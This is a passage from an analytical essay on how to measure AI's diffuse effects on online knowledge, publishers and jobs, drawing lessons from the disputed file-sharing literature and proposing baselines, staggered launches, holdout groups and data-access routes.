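Ibrahim and Zaki rule out a fall of more than 3.4 percent in the advice communities. That bound is so close to zero partly because the estimate happened to come out positive. Their design had an 80 percent chance of detecting a decline only if it was at least 14 percent. They also checked whether AI-written posts were hiding a loss of human ones. AI posts rose by 2 to 3 points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones, too little to hide an 8 percent decline. The main comparison covers only the first six months after ChatGPT's release, when far fewer people used it than do now.

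Their placebo test is a serious problem for comparisons of one community with its own past. It is less of a problem for the Stack Overflow study, which allowed each site its own trend and found a break too abrupt to be explained by slow drift. People may use Stack Overflow and Reddit differently. A programmer with an error message needs a fix, while someone asking Reddit about a dispute with a landlord may also want to hear from people who have been through it.

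*What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that questions on a forum for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, while the typical wait for a first answer grew from 3.4 to 12.8 hours. But the most experienced users' share of accepted answers had already fallen from 53.5 percent in 2020 to 10.9 percent in 2022, before chatbots arrived. Chatbots may have replaced many of the forum's questions, but a fall in the number of people building on Ethereum would also have reduced them, and researchers can't separate the two effects using the forum's records.

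### Fewer questions or better answers

A drop in questions on Stack Overflow is not a loss if the missing ones were repetitive. Someone who quickly gets a good answer from a chatbot is better off, and the site may be better without another question about sorting a list. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to sort 54,600 of the site's questions about Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from 33 percent of the total before ChatGPT to about 7 percent three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 percent.

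These figures are shares, which can mislead when the total changes. If Stack Overflow had received 1,000 Python questions a week before ChatGPT and 250 three years later, basic questions would have fallen from 330 to about 17 a week, and advanced ones from 150 to 135. The share of advanced questions would have risen sharply even though their number fell. Their number would have grown only if the weekly total had stayed above about 28 percent of its old level.

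Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no change in votes on Stack Overflow posts during the first six months after ChatGPT's release. If ChatGPT had displaced only poor questions, the remaining posts should have received better scores, so this suggests that useful posts disappeared too. The evidence is somewhat weak, because voters judge posts against whatever else is on the site, and the early months are a poor guide to 2025.

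Whatever the quality of the lost questions, the answers have become private. When a programmer solved a problem on Stack Overflow, thousands of others could find the solution through a search engine, and someone could correct it if it was wrong, whereas a chatbot's answer reaches one person. This hardly matters for old problems, because the old answers are still online. But a bug in software released last month may have no public answer, and future AI models will have less human writing on it to learn from.

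### Visits to Wikipedia and to publishers

Wikipedia allows a similar comparison because it has editions in many languages and ChatGPT was not available everywhere. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) covered twelve editions, some in languages whose speakers mostly had access and others, such as Farsi and Russian, whose speakers mostly did not. Page views were significantly lower after ChatGPT's release only in the Swedish edition. With twelve tests at the 5 percent level, there is a 46 percent chance of at least one such result even if nothing has changed. The number of edits changed significantly in several editions, but most of those were in languages whose speakers mostly lacked access.

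*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compared Wikipedia articles that were similar to a chatbot's answer on the same topic with articles that were very different, since readers should abandon the similar ones first. Among articles up to six months old, views and edits of the similar ones barely changed after ChatGPT's release, while those of the dissimilar ones rose. The resulting gap counts as harm only if the similar articles would also have grown without ChatGPT, which the comparison assumes.

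Publishers of news and reference sites have stronger evidence of harm. In the experiment that hid Google's AI summaries from some users, the summaries cut visits from Google to other websites by about 16 percent. At that rate, a site that gets half its visits from Google would lose about 8 percent of its traffic. The loss would be closer to 20 percent if nearly every search that leads to the site triggered a summary, as may happen with medical questions. A site that has lost 40 percent has probably lost readers for other reasons too. Some may now ask a chatbot instead of opening Google, which the experiment could not detect because it recruited only Google users.

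A publisher's traffic records cannot show whether AI summaries caused a drop in visits, because they don't record people who read a summary and stopped there. Fewer visits from social media or a change in Google's ranking would look much the same in the total. To learn more from trends, researchers would have to compare sites whose topics often trigger summaries with similar sites whose topics rarely do, and check that traffic to the two groups was moving in parallel before the summaries began. Some sites may gain from the summaries. Ibrahim and Zaki cite an estimate that Google's summaries raised the number of comments in Reddit communities by 12 percent without any detectable change in posts.

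### From changed inputs to a measured loss

All these figures measure what people write, publish and click on. A loss of knowledge would mean that people know less or solve problems less well. Researchers could look for this among programmers by timing how long they take to fix a bug in new software, with and without a chatbot, and repeating the test every year. If public answers were disappearing faster than chatbots improved, the times would get longer. Counting posts on Stack Overflow cannot show this, because posts would also fall if chatbots were making every programmer faster.

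Accuracy has a similar gap. The share of false statements in what people read and believe matters more than the share on the web. If AI doubled the number of false pages but nobody visited the new ones, the web would become less accurate without leaving its readers worse informed. Conversely, a popular chatbot that gave a wrong answer to a common medical question could leave people worse informed without adding a page to the archive.

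Measuring changes in trust requires a baseline from before the technology arrived, and most surveys began too late. Dolezal and colleagues asked Americans only once, after AI text was already common, whether they were seeing more falsehoods. Deezer asked its questions in both 2025 and 2026, and the share of people in the United States who consider AI a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points to 37 percent. The drop is large, but the question measures opinions about AI, which news coverage can shift, rather than trust in what people hear or read.

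Lai and colleagues examined one case in detail, the fear that fabricated scientific papers will erode knowledge. They concluded that researchers would need two baselines, the rate at which journals rejected or retracted unreliable papers before AI, and public trust in science over the same years. The retraction rate is hard to interpret because it also rises when journals check papers more closely, which AI detectors have made easier. It also counts every paper equally, although a fabricated paper that nobody reads does no harm and one that leads hospitals to change the dose of a drug could do a great deal.

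## Why reviews of the same studies disagreed

Reviewers who read much the same file-sharing studies came to opposite conclusions. In *File-Sharing and Copyright*, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2009) put the typical estimate at about 20 percent and inferred that other developments must have had a profound effect on record sales. Liebowitz converted twelve studies to a common scale and concluded that most of them attributed the whole decline in sales up to about 2005 to file sharing. In *Friends or foes*, Hardy, Krawczyk and Tyrowicz (2015) pooled research on several media and could not reject the hypothesis that piracy has no effect on sales.

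### One loss on three scales

Suppose album sales fall from 100 to 77.5, about as far as US sales fell between 1999 and 2002. Suppose also that file sharing accounts for 15.5 of the 22.5 lost sales, and that people download as many albums as they buy.

| Scale | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss as a share of current sales | 15.5 / 77.5 | 20% |
| Loss as a share of the decline | 15.5 / 22.5 | 69% |
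| Sales lost per album downloaded | 15.5 / 77.5 | 0.2 |

All three results are correct, but a reader who mistakes 20 percent of sales for 20 percent of the decline will think that other causes did four times as much damage as file sharing, when in this example they did less than half as much. Calculating the total loss from the third scale also requires the number of downloads. If people downloaded twice as many albums and each download still displaced 0.2 sales, the loss would be 31 albums, more than the whole decline.

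The published version of Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's *File Sharing and Copyright* (2010) states in its abstract that file sharing caused no more than 20 percent of the recent decline in sales. That figure mixes three estimates, of which only Hong's, at 20 percent, measured a share of the decline. Peitz and Waelbroeck had estimated that downloads cut CD sales by 20 percent between 1998 and 2002, and Rob and Waldfogel that each album downloaded led to 0.2 fewer purchases. Liebowitz converts the estimates by Peitz and Waelbroeck, Rob and Waldfogel, and Hong to 125, 35 and 20 percent of the decline, respectively.

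Hong's own figure is also doubtful. After he corrected for the changing mix of internet users, his overall estimate was 40 percent of the decline. He got 20 percent by counting the effect as zero in groups of households where it was not statistically significant. Liebowitz rightly objects that an imprecise estimate is no reason to assume the effect is zero.

### Checking the 100 percent

Liebowitz's table of twelve studies includes only studies that found harm. The average share of the decline attributed to file sharing is about 104 percent, using the midpoint where he gives a range. He reports that adding the two published studies that found no effect lowers the average to 89 percent.

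He had decent reasons for leaving out three other studies that Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf had cited as showing no effect. One was a draft labelled version 0.1, which its author never finished, and another was about old films shown on television. The third measured how long albums stayed in the charts. Its lead author said that it had been wrongly described as showing no link with sales and that it had found shorter survival overall.

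Liebowitz's other choices matter more. Two of the twelve studies are his own, including the argument by elimination, which he counts as 100 percent. Another of the twelve, a 2007 study by Hong, does not correct for the mix of internet users. Hong asked him not to give it equal weight, but Liebowitz kept it, noting that removing it would change little.

At least one conversion also looks wrong. In Waldfogel's survey of students, each downloaded song displaced 0.27 purchases, and students downloaded 6.7 songs for every 5.5 they bought, so the loss was 33 percent of current sales. Liebowitz divided this by the 50 percent fall in the industry's sales and got 66 percent of the decline, but that fall is a share of 1999 sales, not current sales. If sales fell from 100 to 50, a loss of 33 percent of current sales is 16.5, which is 33 percent of the decline. In the example above, the same error would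 turn 69 percent into 89.

The share of the sales decline attributed to file sharing also depends on which decline is used. Liebowitz divided Zentner's European estimate, a 7.4 percent loss, by a 3.8 percent fall in European unit sales and got 195 percent. By his own figures, real revenue outside the United States had fallen 15.5 percent by 2002, the year Zentner's calculation applied to. Dividing by that decline gives 48 percent. Neither decline covers exactly Zentner's seven countries.

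The table makes these changes one after another.

| Studies included | Average share of the decline |
|---|---|
| The 12 that found harm | 104% |
| Plus the 2 that found no effect | 89% |
| Minus Liebowitz's own 2 and Hong's uncorrected one | 76% |
| With Waldfogel's result recalculated | 73% |
| With Zentner's result set against the 15.5% fall | 60% |

Even the last figure is three times the "typical" fifth, so Liebowitz is right that Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf understated what the literature had found. But his stronger claim, that most studies attribute the whole decline to file sharing, is wrong. After excluding his own two studies and Hong's uncorrected one and including the two null results, only 4.5 of 11 studies do so by his way of counting, which gives half a point to a study with mixed results. An earlier draft, *The Metric is the Message*, went further, applying the claim to the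 whole decline "over the last decade". The published version stops at about 2005.

This kind of average also gives precise and imprecise estimates the same weight, and Liebowitz says he ignores confidence intervals. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's 2007 study counts as zero in the average, although the interval around their simplest holiday estimate extends to a sales loss equal to about 40 percent of the decline since 1999.

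Weighting by precision would not remove errors that the studies share, such as the bias from using internet access or computer ownership as a proxy for downloading. If ten studies each overstate the loss by 20 points for this reason, so does their average. Liebowitz thinks this bias is small.

### Counting verdicts

A simpler kind of review counts the studies that found harm. Danaher, Smith and Telang, in *The Truth About Piracy*, listed 25 peer-reviewed articles and counted 22 that did. Those 22 are less uniform than the total suggests. One is their own study of NBC's withdrawal from iTunes, from which they quote a rise in piracy, not a fall in sales. Another compared films pirated before their release with films pirated afterwards, so it cannot show what would have happened without piracy. A third is the study of chart survival, which Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf had counted among the studies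 that did not find harm. The Motion Picture Association of America funded an earlier review by Smith and Telang, *Assessing the academic literature regarding the impact of media piracy on sales* (2012).

Counting significant results and pooling estimates can lead to different conclusions, as happened with Hardy and colleagues' meta-analysis. In *The True Damages of Online Piracy* (2015), the think tank ITIF cited the meta-analysis's count, in which 60 percent of papers on music and 54 percent of those on film found significant harm, as support for what it already considered obvious. Hardy and colleagues concluded from the same papers that, across the literature as a whole, an effect of zero could not be rejected.

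Most studies can find harm even when their average effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Suppose six studies find that piracy cuts sales by 10 percent, two find no effect and two find a 15 percent gain. The average is a loss of 3 percent with a standard error of about 3.3 points. The 95 percent interval runs from a loss of about 10 percent to a gain of about 4 percent, so a simple test cannot reject zero.

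The published version of *Friends or foes* (2020) reached the same conclusion and added that the film and music industries differ substantially, which makes a single average less useful. In Mazzei, Martinelli and colleagues' *Digital piracy in times of Covid-19* (2025), a survey in 14 countries, minors who watched more films and series illegally also watched more legally, while those who read more pirated books read fewer legal ones. Pooling two such effects could give an average of roughly zero that describes neither.

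### The Commission study and its headlines

In 2014 the European Commission paid the consultancy Ecorys €360,000 to estimate how piracy affects sales of music, films, books and games. Ecorys surveyed nearly 30,000 internet users in six countries and delivered its report in May 2015. The Commission published it only in September 2017, after Julia Reda, a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, requested it under the EU's freedom of information rules.

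*Estimating displacement rates of copyrighted content in the EU* (van der Ende, Poort and colleagues, 2015) found no "robust statistical evidence" of lost sales in general, but cautioned that this "does not necessarily mean that piracy has no effect". The Next Web (2017) wrote in its headline that the EU had paid for a report that "concluded piracy isn't harmful", and Daily Sabah (2017) wrote in its own that the report "reveals piracy doesn't harm sales". Both articles included the warning. Reda (2017) wrote more carefully that there was no evidence of displacement except for recent blockbusters.

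The music results were too imprecise to rule out either a large loss of sales or no loss. Van der Ende and colleagues used respondents' moral attitudes as an instrument, assuming that people who are relaxed about minor wrongdoing pirate more but do not otherwise differ in how much music they buy. Counting ten tracks as an album, they estimated that each illegally downloaded album displaced 0.23 purchases of CDs or records. That is close to Rob and Waldfogel's estimate of 0.2, which is generally counted as a finding of harm. But the standard error was 0.16, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.54 purchases to a gain of 0.08. By the 2.8 rule, the survey could reliably detect displacement only if each downloaded album replaced at least about 0.45 purchases.

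The instrument is also questionable. Van der Ende and colleagues chose it partly because its results looked credible, after other instruments had produced effects from −300 to +300 percent for some channels. They say its validity remains an open question.

For 100 recent top films, the European study used a different method. It asked people which ones they had seen and how, then compared each person's viewing of films released in different years. Every ten illegal first viewings displaced four legal ones. How the results compare with an earlier survey of American students by Rob and Waldfogel again depends on the measure. The European study found less displacement per illegal viewing (34 percent against 76, counting repeat viewings) but a larger loss of sales (5.2 percent against 3.5), because people were pirating more.

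According to WIPR's *European Commission denies hiding results of piracy report*, a Commission spokesperson denied suppressing the study and called its results outside the top films "statistically inconclusive". That description is fair, but she went too far in also saying that nothing in the results cast doubt on the effect of piracy on sales, since the estimate for games was a gain in legal transactions.

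Because of the delay, anyone who reviewed the literature between 2015 and 2017 could not include one of the largest surveys on the subject. If funders tend to hold back inconclusive results, reviews of the published studies will lean towards whichever side produces clear ones.

### Lost sales or lost music

Reviewers also disagreed about what counts as harm. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf argue that copyright exists to encourage new works, so lost sales matter only if artists cannot make up the income elsewhere and therefore produce less. By their figures, music sales fell 15 percent between 1997 and 2007, but sales and concerts together grew 5 percent, or 66 percent with iPods included. The 66 percent figure is a poor guide to musicians' incomes because the money for an iPod goes to Apple. The 15 percent fall is mild partly because it is measured from 1997, before the peak. Liebowitz finds that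 real US revenue fell 47 percent from 1999 to 2007.

They also point out that the number of albums released each year rose from 35,516 in 2000 to 79,695 in 2007. People kept making records, but only 950 of the 2007 releases sold more than 25,000 copies. The number of releases would barely change if a few dozen albums that millions of people would have loved were never made.

*Music Piracy and its Effects on Demand, Supply, and Welfare* (Waldfogel 2011) separated the effect on revenue from the effect on new music. It measured quality using sales and airplay as well as critics' retrospective lists. If one year's songs are better than another's, people should buy and play them more at the same age. For example, if songs from 2002 got 3 percent of airplay four years after release, and songs from 1996 got 2 percent at the same age, listeners seem to prefer the 2002 songs. The critics' lists had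 shown no drop in quality after Napster, and the sales and airplay measures suggested that quality rose.

The same researcher found both that downloads displaced purchases and that listeners did not end up with worse music. Reviewers will cite the first result if they care about record companies and the second if they care about listeners.

Cheaper recording may have hidden a loss of good music, but Indian films avoid that complication. According to Smith (2020), in *Copyright Law in Foreign Jurisdictions*, Telang and Waldfogel found that Indian producers made fewer films, with lower ratings, after video recorders made piracy easy. No fall in production costs offset the effect of piracy during that period. Films cost far more to make than albums, so the result may not apply to music, but it shows that piracy can reduce the supply of new work.

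### Two AI estimates on one scale

Estimates of AI's effect on young workers are just as easy to misread. In the American payroll data, young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in other jobs. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not, and ruled out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point in the early-career share of jobs. The first number is nearly 60 times the second, but they measure different things. The first is a percentage gap in employment, and the second is a limit on the difference in a share of jobs.

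But early-career workers held only about 8 percent of the Danish jobs, so a third of a point is about 4 percent of their employment. That limit is for a 35-point difference in chatbot use between the two kinds of workplace. For a move from no use to universal use, it scales up to about 12 percent. The best estimate is still zero, so the two studies do disagree, but by much less than the published figures suggest.

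Liebowitz's scale would not help here. It needs a decline to take a share of, and total employment in the American payroll sample grew.

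## What to set up before adoption is complete

Most ways of measuring AI's effects require a comparison with people or places that have had less exposure to it. These become scarcer as AI spreads, so evidence that is fairly easy to collect now may later be difficult or impossible to get.

### Why comparisons weaken as adoption spreads

If a study samples *N* people at random and a share *p* of them are exposed to AI, the standard error of the gap between exposed and unexposed people is proportional to 1/√(*Np*(1 − *p*)). Since *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 at 50 percent adoption and 0.0475 at 95 percent, the study needs about five times as many people at 95 percent for the same precision. The table applies this to the earlier example of a half-point rise in an unemployment rate of 8 percent, assuming that workers' outcomes are independent and the study has 80 percent power.

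| Share exposed | Total sample needed | Unexposed people in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92,000 | 46,000 |
| 75% | 123,000 | 31,000 |
| 90% | 256,000 | 26,000 |
| 95% | 486,000 | 24,000 |
| 99% | 2.3 million | 23,000 |

The study needs at least 23,000 unexposed people, no matter how many exposed people it has. Researchers could search for non-users instead of sampling at random, but at 95 percent adoption they would have to contact an average of 20 people to find each one. The few people still avoiding AI would also be unusual in other ways, which makes selection bias worse.

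Spillovers increase the required sample further. If non-users suffer 60 percent of the harm that users do, the gap between them is 0.2 points instead of 0.5, which multiplies the sample by 6.25. At 95 percent adoption, the study would then need 3 million people.

Adoption is not yet complete. Parikh and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 57 percent of American adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. About a fifth of college-educated adults used it daily, compared with 8 percent of other adults. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million users in the European Union, about 35 percent of the population. Around two thirds of firms in several rich countries use AI.

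A study at 57 percent adoption needs only 2 percent more people than one at 50 percent, so sample size is not yet a reason to hurry. But spillovers and selection are already a problem, and adoption could rise quickly. The time left also depends on the kind of use. It is mostly too late to compare people who have and have not tried a chatbot, but researchers can still compare light with heavy use, or study features that companies have yet to launch.

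### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a related problem in 1980. Early on, society can still control a technology but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that people cite this dilemma far more often than they engage with his advice on it. He recommended keeping several options open and preferring decisions with a low "control cost", the cost of correcting a mistake. When that cost is unknown, he favoured options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less.

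The dilemma does not always hold. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, rich countries have controlled many technological risks quite well. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before cleaning them up, but they succeeded because the pollutants were measurable and mostly familiar. The article's list of the hardest risks to manage includes those that depend on how people respond to a technology and those from technologies that are diffuse and hard to define, with AI as one example. AI's effects on jobs and information fit both descriptions.

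Waiting to study a diffuse harm may not bring the knowledge that Collingridge's dilemma assumes it will, because the comparison group disappears while researchers wait. Seventeen years after Napster appeared, economists were still arguing about its effect on record sales. They had far more data by then, but no randomly chosen group of listeners who had been kept from file sharing.

### Baselines and staggered launches

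The easiest step is to record outcomes before a new kind of AI spreads. Some baselines already exist. Lai and colleagues note that authorities tracked financial losses from online scams before generative AI, so researchers can check whether those losses have grown. Most of the earlier evidence on influence operations comes from scattered case studies, which don't provide a baseline rate. Institutions that keep records can fill such gaps with little effort. Lai and colleagues suggest that courts could ask everyone who files documents whether and how they used AI, then compare case outcomes with those from earlier years.

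Baselines also make studies more precise. If a person's outcome last year has a correlation of 0.7 with this year's, adjusting for it removes about half of the random variation, so the study needs about half the sample. The main drawback is having to pay for surveys before anyone knows whether there is a problem. In the file-sharing dispute, a baseline already existed because shops had been counting record sales for the charts.

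A staggered launch then lets researchers compare regions that have a new AI feature with regions that don't yet have it. Suppose a country has 40 regions, and a lottery assigns ten to each of four waves, six months apart. The first wave gets the feature 18 months before the last. If the feature reduces visits to reference websites by 1 percent a month, the gap between the first and last waves reaches about 17 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for an eleven-week head start like the one on Change.org.

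Whether researchers would notice depends on the baseline. If regions typically differ by 15 percent for other reasons, comparing the first ten regions with the last ten can reliably detect only a gap of 19 percent or more, by the 2.8 rule. If past data explain most of those differences and leave 3 percent unexplained, the smallest detectable gap is about 4 percent.

Mexico introduced cash payments to poor families in a similar way in the late 1990s. Of 506 villages, 320 chosen at random started in 1998, and the other 186 waited about a year and a half. The AI version delays the feature by an average of nine months per region. If the feature is useful, people go without its benefits for that time, and the company loses revenue. The delay also achieves little if people in the late regions can get the same feature from a rival company, so either the companies would have to agree on a schedule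 or a regulator would have to set one. Staggering by user group instead of by region is easier for a company, but it hides any harm that spreads within a market, which is why the French job-search trial used lotteries at two levels.

### Groups kept without the feature

A staggered launch leaves no comparison group once the last region has the feature. Measuring harms that take five years to appear therefore requires a holdout group, a random set of users who go without the feature for much longer. In a country with 30 million users, a 1 percent holdout is 300,000 people, enough to detect a change of about 0.14 percentage points in an 8 percent unemployment rate if someone can link the users to employment records. The unequal group sizes are not a problem here because the company already has data on everyone else.

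Companies can maintain a holdout for a long time when it suits them. Facebook has kept a random group of about half a percent of its users free of advertisements for years. Economists later asked people in that group and users who see advertisements how much they would have to be paid to give up Facebook, and found no significant difference between the two.

The experiment on Google's AI summaries came close to a holdout but lasted only two weeks. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, counts this as a strength because participants didn't have time to form new habits. The short duration helps in measuring the immediate effect of the summaries, but it is a weakness if the concern is whether they change people's habits.

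A holdout measures only the effect of a person's own use. People in the holdout read the same web and compete for the same jobs as everyone else, so their outcomes already include any harm that reaches non-users. They can also switch to another company's product. If the feature turns out to be clearly good, withholding it becomes hard to defend. Companies could partly avoid this objection by using holdouts for features that appear by default, such as search summaries, rather than for tools that people ask for.

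### Surveys and linked records

National surveys could ask a few questions about AI in the same words every year. In the file-sharing dispute, Liebowitz's census data recorded internet use but not downloading, and asking only whether someone "uses AI" would leave the same gap. Parikh and colleagues suggest recording whether people have access to AI, which tools they use, how intensively, for what purpose, and how much they depend on them. Each question takes interview time and displaces another, so a labour force survey might have room for three or four.

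People cannot report exposure they don't know about, such as an AI system that scored their insurance claim, so researchers would need institutions' records of where they use AI.

Linking usage records to registers would improve on both surveys and company logs. A statistics office could receive each account's monthly hours of use, but not the conversations, and match them to tax records. Researchers would work inside the office's secure system and take out only summary tables. Because the register covers everyone, people missing from the logs would form a comparison group, which the logs alone cannot provide. The Danish study of chatbot users linked survey answers to registers, but most people invited to the survey did not reply.

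The main drawback is the loss of privacy. Even monthly totals would let the state know who uses a chatbot heavily, and people might change their behaviour if they knew this. Lai and colleagues raise the same concern about linking AI use to health records. The match would also be imperfect, since people use several companies' products and open accounts under invented names.

### Alarm thresholds set in advance

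Much of the file-sharing dispute was about choices researchers made after seeing their data, and some was about data they never released. To limit such disputes, researchers can register their outcome, comparison and method beforehand, and deposit the data with a third party. Radsch reports that the AI summaries experiment was preregistered.

A government could register thresholds for action in the same way. It might announce that if entry-level hiring in the early regions falls more than 3 percent behind the late ones, and the confidence interval excludes zero, it will delay the next wave by six months. Agreeing on this beforehand makes it harder for either side to change the criteria after seeing the results, but it also commits everyone to an outcome that may prove to be the wrong one.

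Repeated checks need a stricter significance threshold. If researchers test accumulating data ten times at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19 percent. Testing at 0.5 percent each time keeps that chance below 5 percent, but an estimate must then be 2.8 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96, to count as significant.

### Who can see the data

AI companies hold most of the data such a programme would need, and they publish little of it. Anthropic reports which tasks its users bring to Claude. OpenAI publishes its number of search users in the EU, as the law requires. Neither set of figures shows what later happened to the users' jobs or knowledge.

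Companies can also withdraw data access that they grant voluntarily. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A British taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers to accessing social media data (summarised in Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

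The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right instead. It applies in full to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the EU has designated about 25 of them, according to Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Article 40 of the act has two routes for researchers:

- Under Article 40(12), they can ask a company directly for data that is already public on its service. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure.
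- Under Article 40(4), "vetted" researchers can request internal data. They must also belong to a research institution and convince a national regulator that they need the data to study a "systemic risk", such as harm to elections, public health or media pluralism.

The second route has been slow. It should have opened in February 2024 but took effect 20 months later, according to *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* by the campaigning nonprofit AlgorithmWatch. By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). AlgorithmWatch applied in the first week for data on how many people still visit websites after a Google search. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was already using its access, but the nonprofit's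 announcement mentions only the request. Agarwal and Sen's experiment answered much the same question without Google's help.

ChatGPT will soon come under the same rules. The European Commission designated it a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine think it is unsettled whether those duties will cover chats that involve no web search. If they don't, researchers could study how ChatGPT cites news sites but not how people come to rely on it for advice.

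The law also never defines "data", and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies exploit this by offering only aggregated, predefined datasets. Access to public data is of little use for studying chatbots, because their conversations are private. Employment is not among the systemic risks listed in the act, so a study of junior hiring would be hard to fit under it. Article 40 also doesn't oblige companies to stagger launches or keep holdout groups, so the most valuable request might be for the results of experiments they have already run on their own users.

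### What drug-safety monitoring offers

Drug regulators face a similar problem. Trials before approval are too small and short to reveal rare or slow-developing side effects, so regulators keep monitoring drugs after they go on sale. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, and manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel system also searches insurance records, comparing people who took a drug with similar people who did not.

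Reports from doctors and patients would do little to reveal diffuse harms. A patient with a rash may suspect a new pill, but a graduate who can't find a job has no particular reason to suspect AI. Searching records is more promising because it compares groups and doesn't depend on anyone noticing the connection. It works for medicines partly because insurers record every prescription, and the same files cover people who never took the drug. The linked registers described above would provide equivalent records for AI. The analogy is weaker in that companies keep changing their models, while a pill's formula stays the same.

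Acting early on signs of harm can prevent some harm and cause other harm, as happened with the vaccine RotaShield. American authorities licensed it in August 1998 against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. By July 1999 they had about 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction after vaccination, and they recommended suspending its use. Later studies confirmed the risk, at roughly one case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, so the quick action prevented harm to American children. But the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine everywhere, and no widely used replacement arrived until 2006. Meanwhile, rotavirus was killing several hundred thousand children a year, mostly in poor countries. For those children, the benefits of the vaccine would have far outweighed the risk.

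### How much evidence should come before action

In September 2025 an American judge, Amit Mehta, rejected a remedy that would have let publishers withhold their content from Google's AI products. He did not doubt that publishers faced new problems, but no publisher had testified, and he wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". Radsch, who campaigns for publishers' rights, points out that the evidence arrived a few months later, when the experiment found that AI summaries raised the share of searches that ended without a website visit from 54 to 73 percent. Mehta could only rule on the evidence before him, but Google had records of those clicks all along, and the case shows the difficulty of placing the burden of proof on the side without the data.

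The first reason to act on weak signals is that some harms are hard to reverse. If firms stop training juniors for five years, a regulator cannot quickly recreate the experienced staff they would have become. A diffuse harm may also never produce more than weak signals, since a study with little power will usually miss it. Political pressure also tends to favor a new technology, because its benefits are often immediate and go to identifiable people who will defend it, while its harms are delayed and spread over people who may not know they have been hurt. Li and colleagues argue that uncertainty should lead to better studies rather than a lower priority. Some regulators have already acted on suspicion, at least by investigating. In April 2026, after a complaint from newspaper publishers, Italy's communications watchdog referred Google's AI search to the EU over concerns that it may harm publishers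 (Reuters, *Italy's media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools*, 2026).

There is also a good case for waiting. Alan Greenspan's warning about home taping came just before a decade of growth in record sales. A statistically significant estimate from a small study usually overstates the effect, and the first study of Italy's ChatGPT ban reported much more dramatic results than the second. Restrictions also harm people, and those harms are just as diffuse. A patient who would have understood her diagnosis with a chatbot's help will never know what she missed. Early rules may also target the wrong uses, because nobody yet knows which ones do the damage. Google told DW that an EU antitrust inquiry into its AI summaries "risks stifling innovation". The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the risk is real.

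A small calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose a feature has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, and a response would prevent a loss of 100 units if it is. Responding to a harmless feature loses 10 units if the response is a six-month pause in the launch and 100 units if it is a lasting ban. Monitoring has 80 percent power to detect the harm at the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. The expected loss is 0.8 × the false-alarm rate × the loss from a needless response, plus 0.2 × the miss rate × 100.

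| Rule | False alarms if harmless | Misses if harmful | Expected loss with a pause | Expected loss with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never respond | 0% | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| Respond at 1.96 standard errors | 2.5% | 20% | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Respond at 1 standard error | 16% | 4% | 2.0 | 13.4 |
| Respond without any data | 100% | 0% | 8 | 80 |

In this example, the best threshold for a pause is about 1.1 standard errors, while the best threshold for a ban is about 1.9, close to the usual cutoff for statistical significance. The right standard of evidence therefore depends on the response, and requiring statistical significance before acting makes sense only when the response has large downsides.

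The quality of the monitoring matters as much as the threshold. If its statistical power were only 17 percent, waiting for a significant result before pausing would have an expected loss of 16.8, twice that of pausing without any data. So a government that doesn't set up comparisons may have to choose between acting without good evidence and waiting for proof that its data will probably never provide.

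The numbers are invented, and real ones would be contested. If the chance of harm were 2 percent instead of 20, the usual threshold would have a lower expected loss than the looser one even for the pause (0.6 against 1.6). The example also assumes that a response prevents the whole loss, but a late response to an entrenched technology would prevent only part of it. Finally, it adds up losses as if they fell on the same people. A pause in AI summaries might make searching slightly less convenient and keep some publishers from closing, and there is no formula for weighing one against the other.
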